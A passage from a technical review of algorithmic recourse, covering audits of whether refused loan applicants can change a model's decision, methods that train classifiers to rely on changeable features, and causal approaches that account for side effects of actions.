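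Kothari and colleagues claim that infeasibility arises only under complex constraints. As support, they write in the main text that recourse appears feasible for about 99% of people under monotonicity and whole-number constraints. In the appendix table, however, the figure is near 99% for the action set without monotonicity and 85.9% for the one with it. The table is the better guide because the appendix specifies what each action set contains.

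A method that checks features one at a time misses more than a third of the fixed predictions on HELOC, so an auditor who wants a full count still needs the rules that link features.

Monotonicity constraints also improve the suggestions. Without them, the integer program picks the smallest change in either direction, and only 4.4% of refused applicants get a suggestion they could follow. With them, 44.8% do. The constraints are easy to state, and most search methods can enforce them.

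The split between monotonicity and linking rules depends on the order in which the researchers added them. If they had added the linking rules first, those rules might have accounted for some of the 14 points. The study has no such split for XGBoost or the random forest because it built exhaustive reachable sets only for the full constraints.

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) instead start with the full constraints and relax one at a time. They tried this on a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested. Of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, 17.3% had predictions that would stay fixed even if their prior arrests could be erased. Allowing age at release or a record of drug abuse to change produced the largest improvement, which suggests that the developer should reconsider those features. Applying the same procedure to HELOC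 would show which individual constraints are responsible for the 22.2%.

Rules that link features can make some actions possible as well as rule others out. In the German Credit dataset, age can't change on its own, but it rises by a year with each additional year at the same address. The integer program can't represent this link, which may be why it found no action for 1.3% of refused borrowers who did have one.

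### Are the constraints beyond dispute?

Kothari and colleagues set out to use only constraints that nobody could dispute, but several of their printed rules are stricter than that.

On HELOC, the action set holds fixed five features that record whether an outside risk estimate is at least 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80, although such an estimate may well improve after a borrower pays down debt. Another feature records whether the applicant has two or more accounts close to their limit. The action set lets it change from no to yes but not back, even though the applicant can reduce their overall card use. On German Credit, the action set holds job category and housing fixed.

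The rules for Give Me Some Credit let a person's debt ratio rise above 1 but never fall back below it. They also conflict, because one list lets people only add real-estate loans and credit lines, while the accompanying linking rules let people only reduce them. If the audit applied both, nobody could change these features.

Each of these rules could lead the audit to classify a person's prediction as fixed when they have a realistic way to change it. The audit's rates are exact for the stated rules, but they may overstate how many people would have no route under looser rules. An auditor could find out by relaxing the doubtful rules, rebuilding the reachable sets and counting the people who still have no route.

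### Routes that exist but cost too much

The audit is lenient because it counts a route no matter how much effort it takes. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) counts an action only if it stays within an effort limit. It measures each change by how many percentiles it moves the person within the population, and the changes must add up to no more than 10 or 20 percentiles. For ordinary models built with XGBoost or LightGBM, a search found actions within the limit for between 9% and 73% of refused people, depending on the dataset and the limit.

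The 9% comes from XGBoost on the HELOC data with the smaller budget. In the audit without a budget, 77.7% of the applicants refused by XGBoost had a route to approval. The gap suggests that many routes require large changes, but effort doesn't explain all of it, because the two studies prepared the data differently and used different action sets. The search may also have missed some actions within the budget, though probably few. When Hossain and colleagues compared the search with an exact program on models they had trained to provide recourse, the search found actions for 77% of refused people and the exact program for 79%.

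That exact program also weakens one argument for reachable sets. Kothari and colleagues expected any program that encodes both a tree ensemble and the constraints to be too large for an audit. Hossain and colleagues ran one on 35,009 refused people across 384 boosted-tree models, and only one case reached the 20-second limit. Khouna and colleagues' solver can also impose immutability and one-way limits directly, so an auditor who needs only separable constraints on a tree ensemble now has good alternatives. Reachable sets remain useful because they work with any type of model and can handle rules that link features.

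### Groups in which nobody has recourse

An audit of individuals produces a list of people with fixed predictions. Lawless and colleagues try to describe such people by their features. Their method, ReVer, searches for a *box*, a set of lower and upper limits on the features within which everyone has a fixed prediction.

Suppose the lender in the loan example approves at 11, and every applicant can clear their cards and raise their income by up to 2. The best score an applicant can reach is then $2A+I+2-L$, so they need $2A+I-L\ge 9$. Now take everyone with at most three years of history, an income of at most 4 and at least two late payments:

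$$A\le 3,\qquad I\le 4,\qquad -L\le -2$$

Doubling the first inequality and adding the other two gives $2A+I-L\le 8$, which contradicts the requirement. Everyone in the box therefore has a fixed prediction, whatever their card use.

ReVer chooses the limits of the box and the multipliers in the proof at the same time. This means multiplying one unknown by another, so the problem is quadratic and usually harder to solve than a linear one. Among all boxes with a valid proof, ReVer picks the widest, measuring each feature's width as a share of its full range. The auditor can then exclude this box and search for the next. If no box exists, ReVer has proved that everyone in the region has recourse.

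The people with fixed predictions rarely fit into one box. In the example, applicants with at most two years of history, an income of at most 6 and at least two late payments also have fixed predictions, and neither box contains the other. When Lawless and colleagues searched for boxes among all plausible applicants, they found at least 100 in each dataset, although no dataset had more than 50 features. A developer can easily understand a rule such as "men aged 21 to 25", but a hundred rules that combine several features are much harder to act on.

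### What checking only observed people misses

A lender could also audit a group by checking the members it has already seen. Lawless and colleagues tested this approach on logistic regressions trained on half of each dataset. They defined groups by combinations of immutable features, such as a particular age and number of dependents. For each group, they compared the proved answer with what an auditor would conclude from each of three samples: the group's members in the training data, 100 points drawn at random from the group's possible feature values, and the two points with the highest and lowest scores.

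| | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Groups audited | 155 | 715 |
| Everyone in the group has recourse | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| Nobody in the group has recourse | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| *Groups wrongly cleared by checking:* | | |
| Members in the training data | 37.4% | 12.0% |
| 100 random points | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| The highest and lowest scores | 16.8% | 2.8% |

On HELOC, an auditor who checked only the training data would conclude that 91.6% of groups were free of fixed predictions, when the true figure is 54.2%. Checking random points works better because they include combinations of feature values that no observed applicant has. ReVer took an average of 4.7 seconds to fully audit each group on HELOC and 0.13 seconds on Give Me Some Credit.

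Many of the missed cases are hypothetical, because ReVer considers every combination that satisfies the constraints within the range of the data, including ones that no applicant may ever have. A more practical measure counts the groups that had no fixed predictions in the training data but included a real person with one in the other half of the data. These made up 1.9% of groups on HELOC and 3.1% on Give Me Some Credit.

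These smaller figures probably understate the risk for a lender, because it will apply its model to far more people than are in its test data. When Lawless and colleagues repeated the test with training data that overrepresented people likely to be approved, the number of missed groups rose on every dataset. Lenders' repayment records may be skewed in the same way.

ReVer works only for linear classifiers. Lawless and colleagues expect the same formulation to be too slow for tree ensembles, so the XGBoost models and random forests in the individual audits have no comparable group audit.

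### Choosing between equally accurate models

Several models often predict about equally well, so a developer can choose among them on other grounds. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) calls this freedom a key benefit of having many good models. Kothari and colleagues propose choosing the model with the fewest fixed predictions.

Their results show when this is possible. The table gives each model's AUC on test data, which is the probability that it ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter, and the share of refused people with fixed predictions:

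| Dataset | XGBoost: AUC | XGBoost: fixed | Random forest: AUC | Random forest: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.788 | 22.3% | 0.785 | 31.3% |
| German | 0.761 | 7.1% | 0.794 | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.844 | 16.5% | 0.793 | 0.2% |

On HELOC, XGBoost is clearly the better choice because it is slightly more accurate and its rate of fixed predictions is nine percentage points lower. (The paper's text gives the difference as 11%, but its table shows nine points.) On the other two datasets, the model with fewer fixed predictions is less accurate. The difference in accuracy on German Credit may be noise, since the test set has only 200 people, but on Give Me Some Credit a lender would have to give up 0.05 of AUC to remove almost all fixed predictions.

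The rates are shares of refused applicants, so comparing models also requires knowing how many people each one refuses. Suppose one model refuses 50 of 100 applicants and 20% of those refused have fixed predictions, while another refuses 20 of the 100 and 30% of those refused do. The first model excludes 10 people and the second excludes 6, although the second has the higher rate. Kothari and colleagues don't report the number refused, so readers can't tell from their table which model excludes fewer applicants overall.

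They also suggest using the rate of fixed predictions to tune a model's settings during development. A model can give a person recourse by approving a single point in their reachable set, and this may reduce accuracy only slightly if few real applicants have those values. But a developer could also lower the rate by approving odd combinations of features that do little to predict repayment. The audit would count these as routes to approval, even though a lender might refuse to honour them or close them in the next version of the model.

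Lawless and colleagues propose comparing linear models by how much of the feature space their confined boxes cover. This coverage is a lower bound on the share of the space with fixed predictions, so a model with lower coverage may just have more boxes left to find. The measure also weights every combination of feature values equally, regardless of how many people have it.

For model selection to work, the audit must represent the constraints accurately. Cheon and colleagues demonstrate this with 901 models for detecting automated Twitter accounts. The aim here is the reverse of that in credit, because the developer wants few accounts to be able to change their prediction. An audit with simplified constraints selected a model that appeared impossible to manipulate, but 57.1% of its predictions were open to manipulation under the exact constraints. The model selected with the exact constraints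 reduced this to 9.9%, with an AUC of 0.727 compared with 0.763 for the most accurate model.

### Continuous features and uncertain effects

A complete reachable set requires features with a limited number of values. Kothari and colleagues trained their models on features converted to this form, so their proofs are exact for those models. If a lender's model uses income to the nearest dollar, an audit that checks only a few income levels could miss an amount between them that leads to approval. Tree ensembles avoid this problem if the levels match the thresholds in the trees.

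The method also assumes that the effects of an action are certain. Paying off a card might raise a credit score by 10 points, by 40 or not at all, and a reachable set cannot represent the probabilities of these outcomes.

Cheon and colleagues address both limits by drawing actions at random from the action set, together with their possible side effects. If none of the $n$ draws leads to approval, the auditor can conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that less than a share $\tau$ of the possible outcomes would, provided that

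$$n>\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\tau)}.$$

At 95% confidence, 29 draws are enough for a share of 10%, and 299 are enough for a share of 1%. On German Credit, where the researchers could compute the true answers by enumeration, a test with 30 draws detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

But someone with very few working plans still has recourse. At a threshold of 10, the loan applicant's only working plan out of 18 is to clear the cards and raise income by the full 2. That is 5.6% of the plans, so a test with a 10% cutoff could class the applicant as unresponsive, even though they could carry out the plan if someone told them about it. If income and card use were continuous, random draws would almost never hit that exact combination, and more draws would not help. Sampling can therefore flag people who have very few working plans, but proving that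 someone has none requires a method that covers the whole action set.

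## Training classifiers to rely on changeable features

If an applicant's prediction is fixed, no search will find a change they can make to get approved. Ustun and colleagues point out that the lender will keep refusing this person as long as it uses the model. To give them a way to get approved, the lender has to change the model. It can choose a trained model with a lower rate of fixed predictions, or train one to rely more on features that people can change.

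### Leaving out immutable features

The simplest approach is to train only on actionable features, which is the main condition for guaranteeing everyone recourse.

Restricting a model to actionable features may leave it very little to predict with. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, counted only loan amount and duration as actionable among the 20 features of a corrected version of German Credit. They found that models restricted to actionable features often predicted poorly. In *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*, a model restricted in this way on the Taiwan data approved every applicant, so nobody lacked recourse, but the model no longer separated good borrowers from bad ones.

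Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues keep all the features and add a penalty to the training loss, $\mu\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x h(x)\rVert$. The gradient $\nabla_x h(x)$ measures how strongly the model's output responds to each feature, and the mask $m$ selects the features people can't change. An infinitely large $\mu$ would have the same effect as leaving those features out. With moderate values of $\mu$ and a second penalty that makes the model nearly linear around each person, accuracy fell by at most 3% and did not fall on three of five datasets.

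Making a classifier rely less on a fixed feature can help some people and hurt others. In the loan example, account history counts against the applicant with three years of it but helps someone with ten. If the lender ignores history, the person with ten years may have to earn more or borrow less to keep their approval.

### Earlier methods that train for recourse

Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, reward a model during training for giving people recourse. For each person, they minimise

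$$\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\,\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(g(x+\delta),1)$$

where $g$ is the model's score, $y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The first term is ordinary training. The second finds the permitted change that brings the person closest to approval (labelled 1), then adjusts the model so that this change works better. The idea comes from adversarial training, which uses a similar search to make models resist small changes to their inputs. Here the aim is for some of those changes to succeed.

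They then use held-out data to set the decision threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people either get approved or have recourse. A lender could meet this guarantee by approving everyone, so the guarantee is informative only when considered alongside the model's accuracy.

The results below come from models without the guarantee. COMPAS and Bail contain records of criminal defendants, and the favourable prediction is a low risk of reoffending.

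| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, trained for recourse | Recourse found for refused people, ordinary model | Recourse found for refused people, trained for recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that their method provides recourse without sacrificing accuracy, but on COMPAS accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The published rates also imply that the share of people given the favourable prediction on COMPAS rose from about 72% to about 98%, so the perfect recourse rate applies only to the few who were still refused. The Adult result is more convincing because the share of people approved stayed near 30% while the share of refused people with recourse more than doubled, although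 accuracy fell by four points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this training makes a model very sensitive to actionable features, so a person who falls slightly short of a suggested change could be refused again. Ross and colleagues had tested for this by adding small random errors to the suggestions. On the Adult dataset, 86.5% of the suggestions still worked for the model trained this way, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. On COMPAS and Bail, there was no loss.

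Their method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* instead changes how a tree is grown. At each node, the algorithm picks the split that minimizes prediction errors plus a penalty for people who can't gain approval through small enough changes. It then switches some leaves from refusal to approval until enough people can reach an approval leaf through such changes, preferring leaves that help many people and add few errors. In random forests on the HELOC data, the largest shift in any one feature fell from 45 percentiles to 28, averaged over successful actions. A forest that used only actionable features averaged 41.

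### How counterfactual training works

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's counterfactuals resemble real members of the desired class, and to make the model rely less on features that people can't change. They don't reward the model for approving people.

In each round of training, the algorithm samples people from the training data. It assigns each person a target class different from the model's current prediction and pairs them with a real person from that class. A gradient search then changes the sampled person's data, within the declared constraints, until the model's probability for the target class passes a threshold or the search runs out of steps. The algorithm keeps the finished counterfactual $x'$ and an early version $x'_e$, in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount.

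Write $x^+$ for the real person from the target class and $s(\cdot)$ for the score that the model gives that class. Training minimises

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_{1}\bigl[s(x')-s(x^+)\bigr]+\lambda_{2}\,\ell(x'_e,y)+\lambda_{3}\bigl[s(x^+)^2+s(x')^2\bigr].$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real person's, so a counterfactual that looks nothing like approved people gradually stops working. Once counterfactuals resemble real cases, these two changes largely cancel and the term has little effect. The third term trains the model to keep its original decision when the data have barely changed, and the last stops the scores from growing without limit.

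The second term protects immutable features. If the applicant could not change a feature towards the counterfactual's value, the algorithm replaces the applicant's value with the counterfactual's before comparing the two, so the feature contributes nothing to the comparison.

In a linear model, the second term pushes each weight in proportion to $x^+_j-x'_j$. Take the loan applicant at threshold 8, and suppose the search has raised income to 5 and cut card use to 1. The algorithm compares this counterfactual with an approved person:

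| Feature | Counterfactual | Approved person | Push on the weight, unprotected | Push on the weight, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | 3 | 6 | +3 | 0 |
| Income | 5 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Card use | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Without protection, most of the push makes the model rely more on history and late payments, when the applicant needs it to rely on them less. Protection ensures that only income and card use gain influence.

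Altmeyer and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that features are independent and normally distributed within each class, and that each feature has the same spread in every class. Protecting a feature then lowers the model's sensitivity to it relative to the other features, as long as at least one of those is changeable and helps to separate the classes. The proof relies on the direction in which the second term is likely to push the weights at the start of training, and it does not show that the finished model gives anyone recourse.

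### Results on plausibility, cost and accuracy

Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training of the same small neural networks. They used four synthetic datasets, images of handwritten digits, and four tabular datasets: Adult Income, Taiwan Credit Default, Give Me Some Credit and California Housing. On each tabular dataset they protected only an age variable.

They measured implausibility both by a counterfactual's average distance from real members of the target class and by how far the counterfactuals as a group differ from that class. Cost is the total distance moved. Sensitivity to age comes from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. In the table, arrows run from the ordinary model to the new one:

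| Dataset | Implausibility, by distance | Implausibility, by group | Cost, age protected | Sensitivity to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | no clear change | −34% | no clear change | 0.74 → 0.48 |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Taiwan Credit Default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 |

Plausibility improved on all four datasets by at least one measure. The evidence on actionability is weaker, because on both credit datasets the two measures disagree. On Taiwan, the model became less sensitive to age but counterfactuals became more expensive. On Give Me Some Credit, counterfactuals became much cheaper although the model became more sensitive to age, so protecting age can't easily explain the saving. (The zero for Taiwan may also overstate the effect. The researchers rescaled each model's values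 to run from 0 to 1, so it may mean only that age mattered least.)

Cost with protected features fell by an average of 18% across all nine datasets. That average includes synthetic data with two features and a 35% rise on the digit images, so it is weak evidence of what a lender could expect.

Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. When the researchers altered the test data slightly to mislead the models, the new models kept much more of their accuracy. The researchers suggest that the ordinary model's accuracy on Give Me Some Credit came partly from meaningless associations. But those associations helped to predict outcomes for people outside the training data, so a lender would lose accuracy by giving them up. Cost also fell most on Give Me Some Credit, the only tabular dataset where accuracy clearly suffered.

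### Why fewer searches succeed

Counterfactual training also lowered validity, the share of searches that reached the target class:

| Dataset | Ordinary model, no protection | New model, no protection | Ordinary model, age protected | New model, age protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| California Housing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
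| Give Me Some Credit | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The constraint on age is not the cause, since the drop is about as large without it.

Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a drop in validity is expected, because the training removes implausible counterfactuals that require only small changes. They add that a longer search would raise validity, that the counterfactuals found still require smaller changes on most datasets, and that a valid suggestion is of little use if it requires too large a change.

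Validity did not fall most where plausibility improved most, as it should have if the removal of implausible counterfactuals explained the drop. California Housing had the largest improvement in plausibility by group and lost no validity, while Adult lost about 30 points of validity with no clear improvement in plausibility by distance. The researchers say Adult's many categorical features made it hard to generate valid counterfactuals during training, so something particular to that dataset may be responsible.

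The claim about longer searches is plausible but untested. The search stopped after 50 steps, and the researchers don't report running it for longer on the finished models. If more steps brought the Adult figure back to 99%, limited computing time would explain the drop. If they didn't, the new model might lack some routes to recourse that the ordinary model has.

The claim that the new model lowers cost holds when the researchers protect features, as average cost fell on seven of the nine datasets. Without protection, it fell on only four. These averages cover only the searches that succeeded. On Adult with age protected, the average cost was 2.19 for the new model and 2.28 for the ordinary one, but the new model's figure leaves out the 30% of searches that failed. If those people needed changes with an average cost of about 2.5, the difference would disappear. Failed searches matter much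 less on Give Me Some Credit, where they made up only 3% of the total.

None of these rates measures recourse for refused applicants. The researchers chose the starting class at random, so some searches turned an approval into a refusal. Only age was protected, so a successful search on the credit data may also have erased a late payment.

### Proxies and the choice of what to protect

Altmeyer and colleagues warn that even if a lender protects every immutable feature, other features may act as *proxies*, which reveal much the same information. For example, a model that relies less on age can rely more on length of account history, which tends to rise with age. The measured sensitivity to age would fall, but a young applicant would be no closer to approval. Leaving age out of the data has the same weakness. The proof for linear models does not cover proxies, because it assumes that the features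 are independent within each class.

Declaring account history immutable would deal with that proxy, but other proxies can be changed, at least in theory. If an applicant changes one without becoming more likely to repay, the lender may approve someone who then defaults. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* warns that easy routes to approval for people who can't repay could contribute to a financial crisis. It proposes letting the lender decide what share of people should have a route to approval, which limits the number of such approvals but doesn't ensure that the routes go to people who can repay.

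Someone also has to declare which features can change, and researchers already disagree about this on the standard datasets. A mistake does more damage in training than in a search for counterfactuals, because it affects every applicant's score until the lender retrains the model, while a search only has to be corrected and run again. Counterfactual training also accepts only limits on single features, so it can't represent rules that link them.

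A lender could protect the right features and still treat people unfairly. Altmeyer and colleagues give an example from the Adult data, where disadvantaged groups may find education and type of employment harder to change. A model that shifts its weight from age to education would look more actionable on average but require more of those groups. They note that other methods carry the same risk. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* recommends checking the actions a model would require of people before deploying it, and a lender could extend that check by comparing how difficult those actions are for different groups.

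## When changing one feature changes others

Most of the searches and training methods described so far check each feature against its own limits, so a suggestion can pass every check and still describe an impossible person. An applicant who gains three more years of account history also gets three years older, so a search that adds the history but holds age fixed tests the model on data the applicant will never have. A credit score raises the same problem because it changes only when other things change.

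*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) traces these problems to the habit of treating a counterfactual as a plan. A counterfactual describes only where the applicant would need to end up. The actions the applicant takes to get there can have side effects, so the differences between the applicant's data and the counterfactual give the right list of actions only if changing those features affects no others.

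### Actions and their consequences

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each feature, which computes the feature from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents all the other, unrecorded factors that affect a person's value for that feature. An *intervention* replaces one feature's equation with a value the person has chosen. The other equations stay the same, so any feature that depends on the changed one changes too.

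In the paper's example, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, which makes 200,000, so they are 25,000 short. If the two features were independent, the applicant would need a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But in this example the balance depends on salary:

$$\text{balance} = 0.3\times\text{salary}+\text{noise}$$

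To find the effect of a 10,000-dollar raise, first compute the noise term from the applicant's current data, which is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Then set salary to 85,000. The equation gives a balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, so the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, exactly the threshold. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, so the applicant needs a raise of 10,000 rather than the 25,000 calculated by treating salary and balance as independent.

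An ordinary search returns the closest counterfactual, which is 5,000 more in the bank, rather than a raise of either size. Karimi and colleagues calculate that this takes about twice as much effort as the smaller raise, after dividing each change by the range of its feature. The raise changes the applicant's data more, but part of that change is a side effect that takes no extra effort.

The equation leaves out time, so it poorly describes how people actually save. Someone who saved 30% of a $75,000 salary would put away $22,500 a year and have the missing $5,000 in under three months, without a raise.

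Write $a_i$ for the person's own change to feature $i$, and $g_i$ for the part of its equation that depends on its causes. If the noise is simply added and stays the same, the data after an action are

$$x'_i=\begin{cases}x_i+a_i & \text{if the person acts on feature } i,\\[2pt] x_i+g_i(\text{causes after})-g_i(\text{causes before}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The search then looks for the set of actions that takes the least effort and for which the classifier approves $x'$. The first line assumes that acting on a feature stops its causes from affecting it, which isn't always realistic. Suppose the applicant borrows 2,000 dollars from family, gets a raise of 6,000, and keeps saving as before. The balance rises by 2,000 from the loan and 1,800 from the raise, and the total again comes to 225,000. Under the first line, the balance would stop at 27,000 and the applicant would be 9,000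 short. The paper therefore allows a second kind of intervention, which adds to a feature while its causes continue to affect it.

Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on real data, using four features from German Credit and equations estimated by linear regression. Under the independent method, a 32-year-old man would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the loan from 24 months to 22. By the paper's measure, this takes 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, the independent suggestions required on average 39% more effort under logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. These reductions in effort depend on the estimated equations, which nobody checked against what borrowers did.

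Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. In a technical report of March 2026, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need a raise of 0.5. If spending rises by $\omega$ for each extra unit of income, the raise they need is

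$$\frac{0.5}{1-\omega}.$$

At $\omega=0.5$ this is a raise of 1, and an applicant who follows the original advice makes only half the required change in the gap. If $\omega$ is 1 or more, no raise is enough. An applicant who can change only their income then cannot change their prediction, although an audit that treated the features as independent would conclude that they could.

### When the equations are uncertain

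Both examples assume the equations are known. In practice a lender would have to estimate them, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that estimated equations can't in general guarantee recourse. Unless the person changes only features that affect no others, a guarantee requires the true equations, which no amount or type of data can confirm.

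Two models can fit the same data but predict different results for the same person. An example from Plečko and colleagues can be read as a training course that raises the average test score from 0 to 1. Someone who hasn't taken the course scores 0.5, and the pass mark is 1. In one model, the trait that put this person half a point above average still helps them after the course, so they would score 1.5 and pass. In the other, the same trait counts against people who take the course, so they would still score 0.5 and fail. If the trait is distributed symmetrically around zero, both models produce the same data, even in a randomised trial, because a trial never shows the same person's result both with and without the course.

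The 2020 study then measured how often advice fails when only the causal graph, which shows which features affect which, is known. It simulated loan applicants with seven features modelled on German Credit: age, gender, education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Applicants could not change the loan duration directly, but changing the loan amount could change it. Because the researchers had written the simulation's equations, they could check whether each recommended action would have led to approval.

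Two methods estimated a single set of equations, by linear regression or by a more flexible kernel regression. A third used a Gaussian process, which keeps a whole range of equations that fit the data. It recommended an action only if the average prediction cleared the threshold by 2.5 standard deviations. A fourth method estimated the average effect on similar people, with the same safety margin. In the table, effort is the size of the change as a percentage of the features' ranges:

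| Source of the equations | Linear classifier: advice works | Effort | Neural network: advice works | Effort | Random forest: advice works | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Linear regression | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Kernel regression | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 | 92% | 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% | 16.3 |
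| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 | 100% | 17.9 |

The 19% probably reflects how close the recommended actions land to the threshold. A method that relies on one set of equations recommends the smallest action that gets the applicant approved, so any overestimate of a side effect leaves them refused. In the salary example, if the balance rose by 25 cents per dollar instead of 30, the 10,000-dollar raise would leave the applicant 2,500 short of the threshold. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its suggestions tend to overshoot the threshold and can still work despite such errors.

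With the linear classifier, the Gaussian process restored full validity with about 14% more effort than the true equations required. But it assumes that the noise is Gaussian and additive. On a smaller simulated model that violated this assumption, its recommendations worked for 95% of people, while recommendations based on averaging over similar people worked for everyone.

Every method in the study received the correct causal graph, and the simulations contained no hidden common causes, but a lender can't be sure of either condition. The study also left out methods that treat features as independent, because it was unclear how to handle features that change as side effects. Its results therefore don't show how much causal advice improves on ordinary advice.

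Even the true equations would not guarantee that advice works if a person's circumstances change before they reapply. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who skipped office hours and scored 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending would add one point, so the student would pass if everything else stayed the same. But sleep and stress also affect the score, and they will be different at the resit. When the model draws new values for both and keeps only ability fixed, the chance of passing is 50%.

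One proposal is for lenders to learn from people who acted on advice and reapplied, since their records describe the same person before and after the action. If the circumstances that change between applications follow the same distribution both times, lenders can already estimate the range of results to expect after an action from ordinary data. This condition would fail if, for example, people did better on a test because they had taken it before.

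### Links that need no estimate

Some links between features hold by definition and don't need to be estimated. Kothari and colleagues write the link between account history and age as $a_{\text{history}}\le a_{\text{age}}$, so age must rise at least as much as account history does. Similar rules set working hours to zero for a person who has no job, and prevent someone who retires from keeping their working days. The retirement rule runs in one direction only, since a person can stop working without retiring. A solver can enforce all of these rules without a model of how the features arose. In the HELOC audit, the linking rules accounted for more than a third of the fixed predictions under logistic regression.

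Such rules don't specify how much a raise would increase an applicant's savings. This matters less for an audit than for advice. If an auditor lets salary and balance both move freely over a wide enough range, the reachable set includes a salary of 85,000 with a balance of 28,000, along with every other pair the true equation could produce. As with other generous constraints, a proof that the model rejects the whole set therefore holds whatever the equation is, but a route found in the set may not exist in reality. The proof may not hold if the auditor freezes a feature that moves as a side effect, as the HELOC action set did with the outside risk estimate.

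### Getting approved without becoming more likely to repay

A borrower can follow feasible advice and get approved without becoming more likely to repay. One suggestion described earlier for a German Credit applicant included registering a telephone. People with a registered telephone may repay more often, but registering one is unlikely to change how someone handles debt.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish *acceptance*, a favourable decision, from *improvement*, a favourable outcome in the world. In their example, a hospital uses symptoms and other facts to predict whether a visitor has Covid. Cough drops may get an infected visitor let in without curing the infection, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk of Covid. They call acceptance without improvement *gaming*. Causal recourse accounts for links between features,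 but they show that it can still recommend gaming because it aims only to change the model's decision.

The method looks for the action that takes the least effort and makes the probability $\gamma$ of a good outcome at least some target. Only actions on causes of the outcome can raise that probability, so the method never recommends treating a symptom.

The applicant also wants to know whether improving will get them approved. Suppose that, among people who take the action, the model's average score equals their true probability of a good outcome. The model approves scores above a threshold $t$. An approved person's score is at most 1 and a refused person's is at most $t$, so if a share $\eta$ get approved, then $\gamma\le\eta+(1-\eta)t$, and therefore

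$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of approval, while a 75% chance of improvement guarantees only 50%. For advice based on groups of similar people, the best possible ordinary predictor meets the condition on average scores if there are no hidden common causes and the new data fall within the range the model was trained on. For individual advice, the guarantee requires a predictor that also uses the applicant's earlier data and the action they took.

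König and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table shows the results for two. In the first, every feature is a cause of the outcome. In the second, the outcome is whether a programmer has senior-level skill. Skill depends on experience and education, and it affects the programmer's activity on GitHub, where programmers publish code. The two causal methods had a confidence target of 95%.

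| Dataset | Advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by a refitted model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| All features are causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All features are causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
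| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

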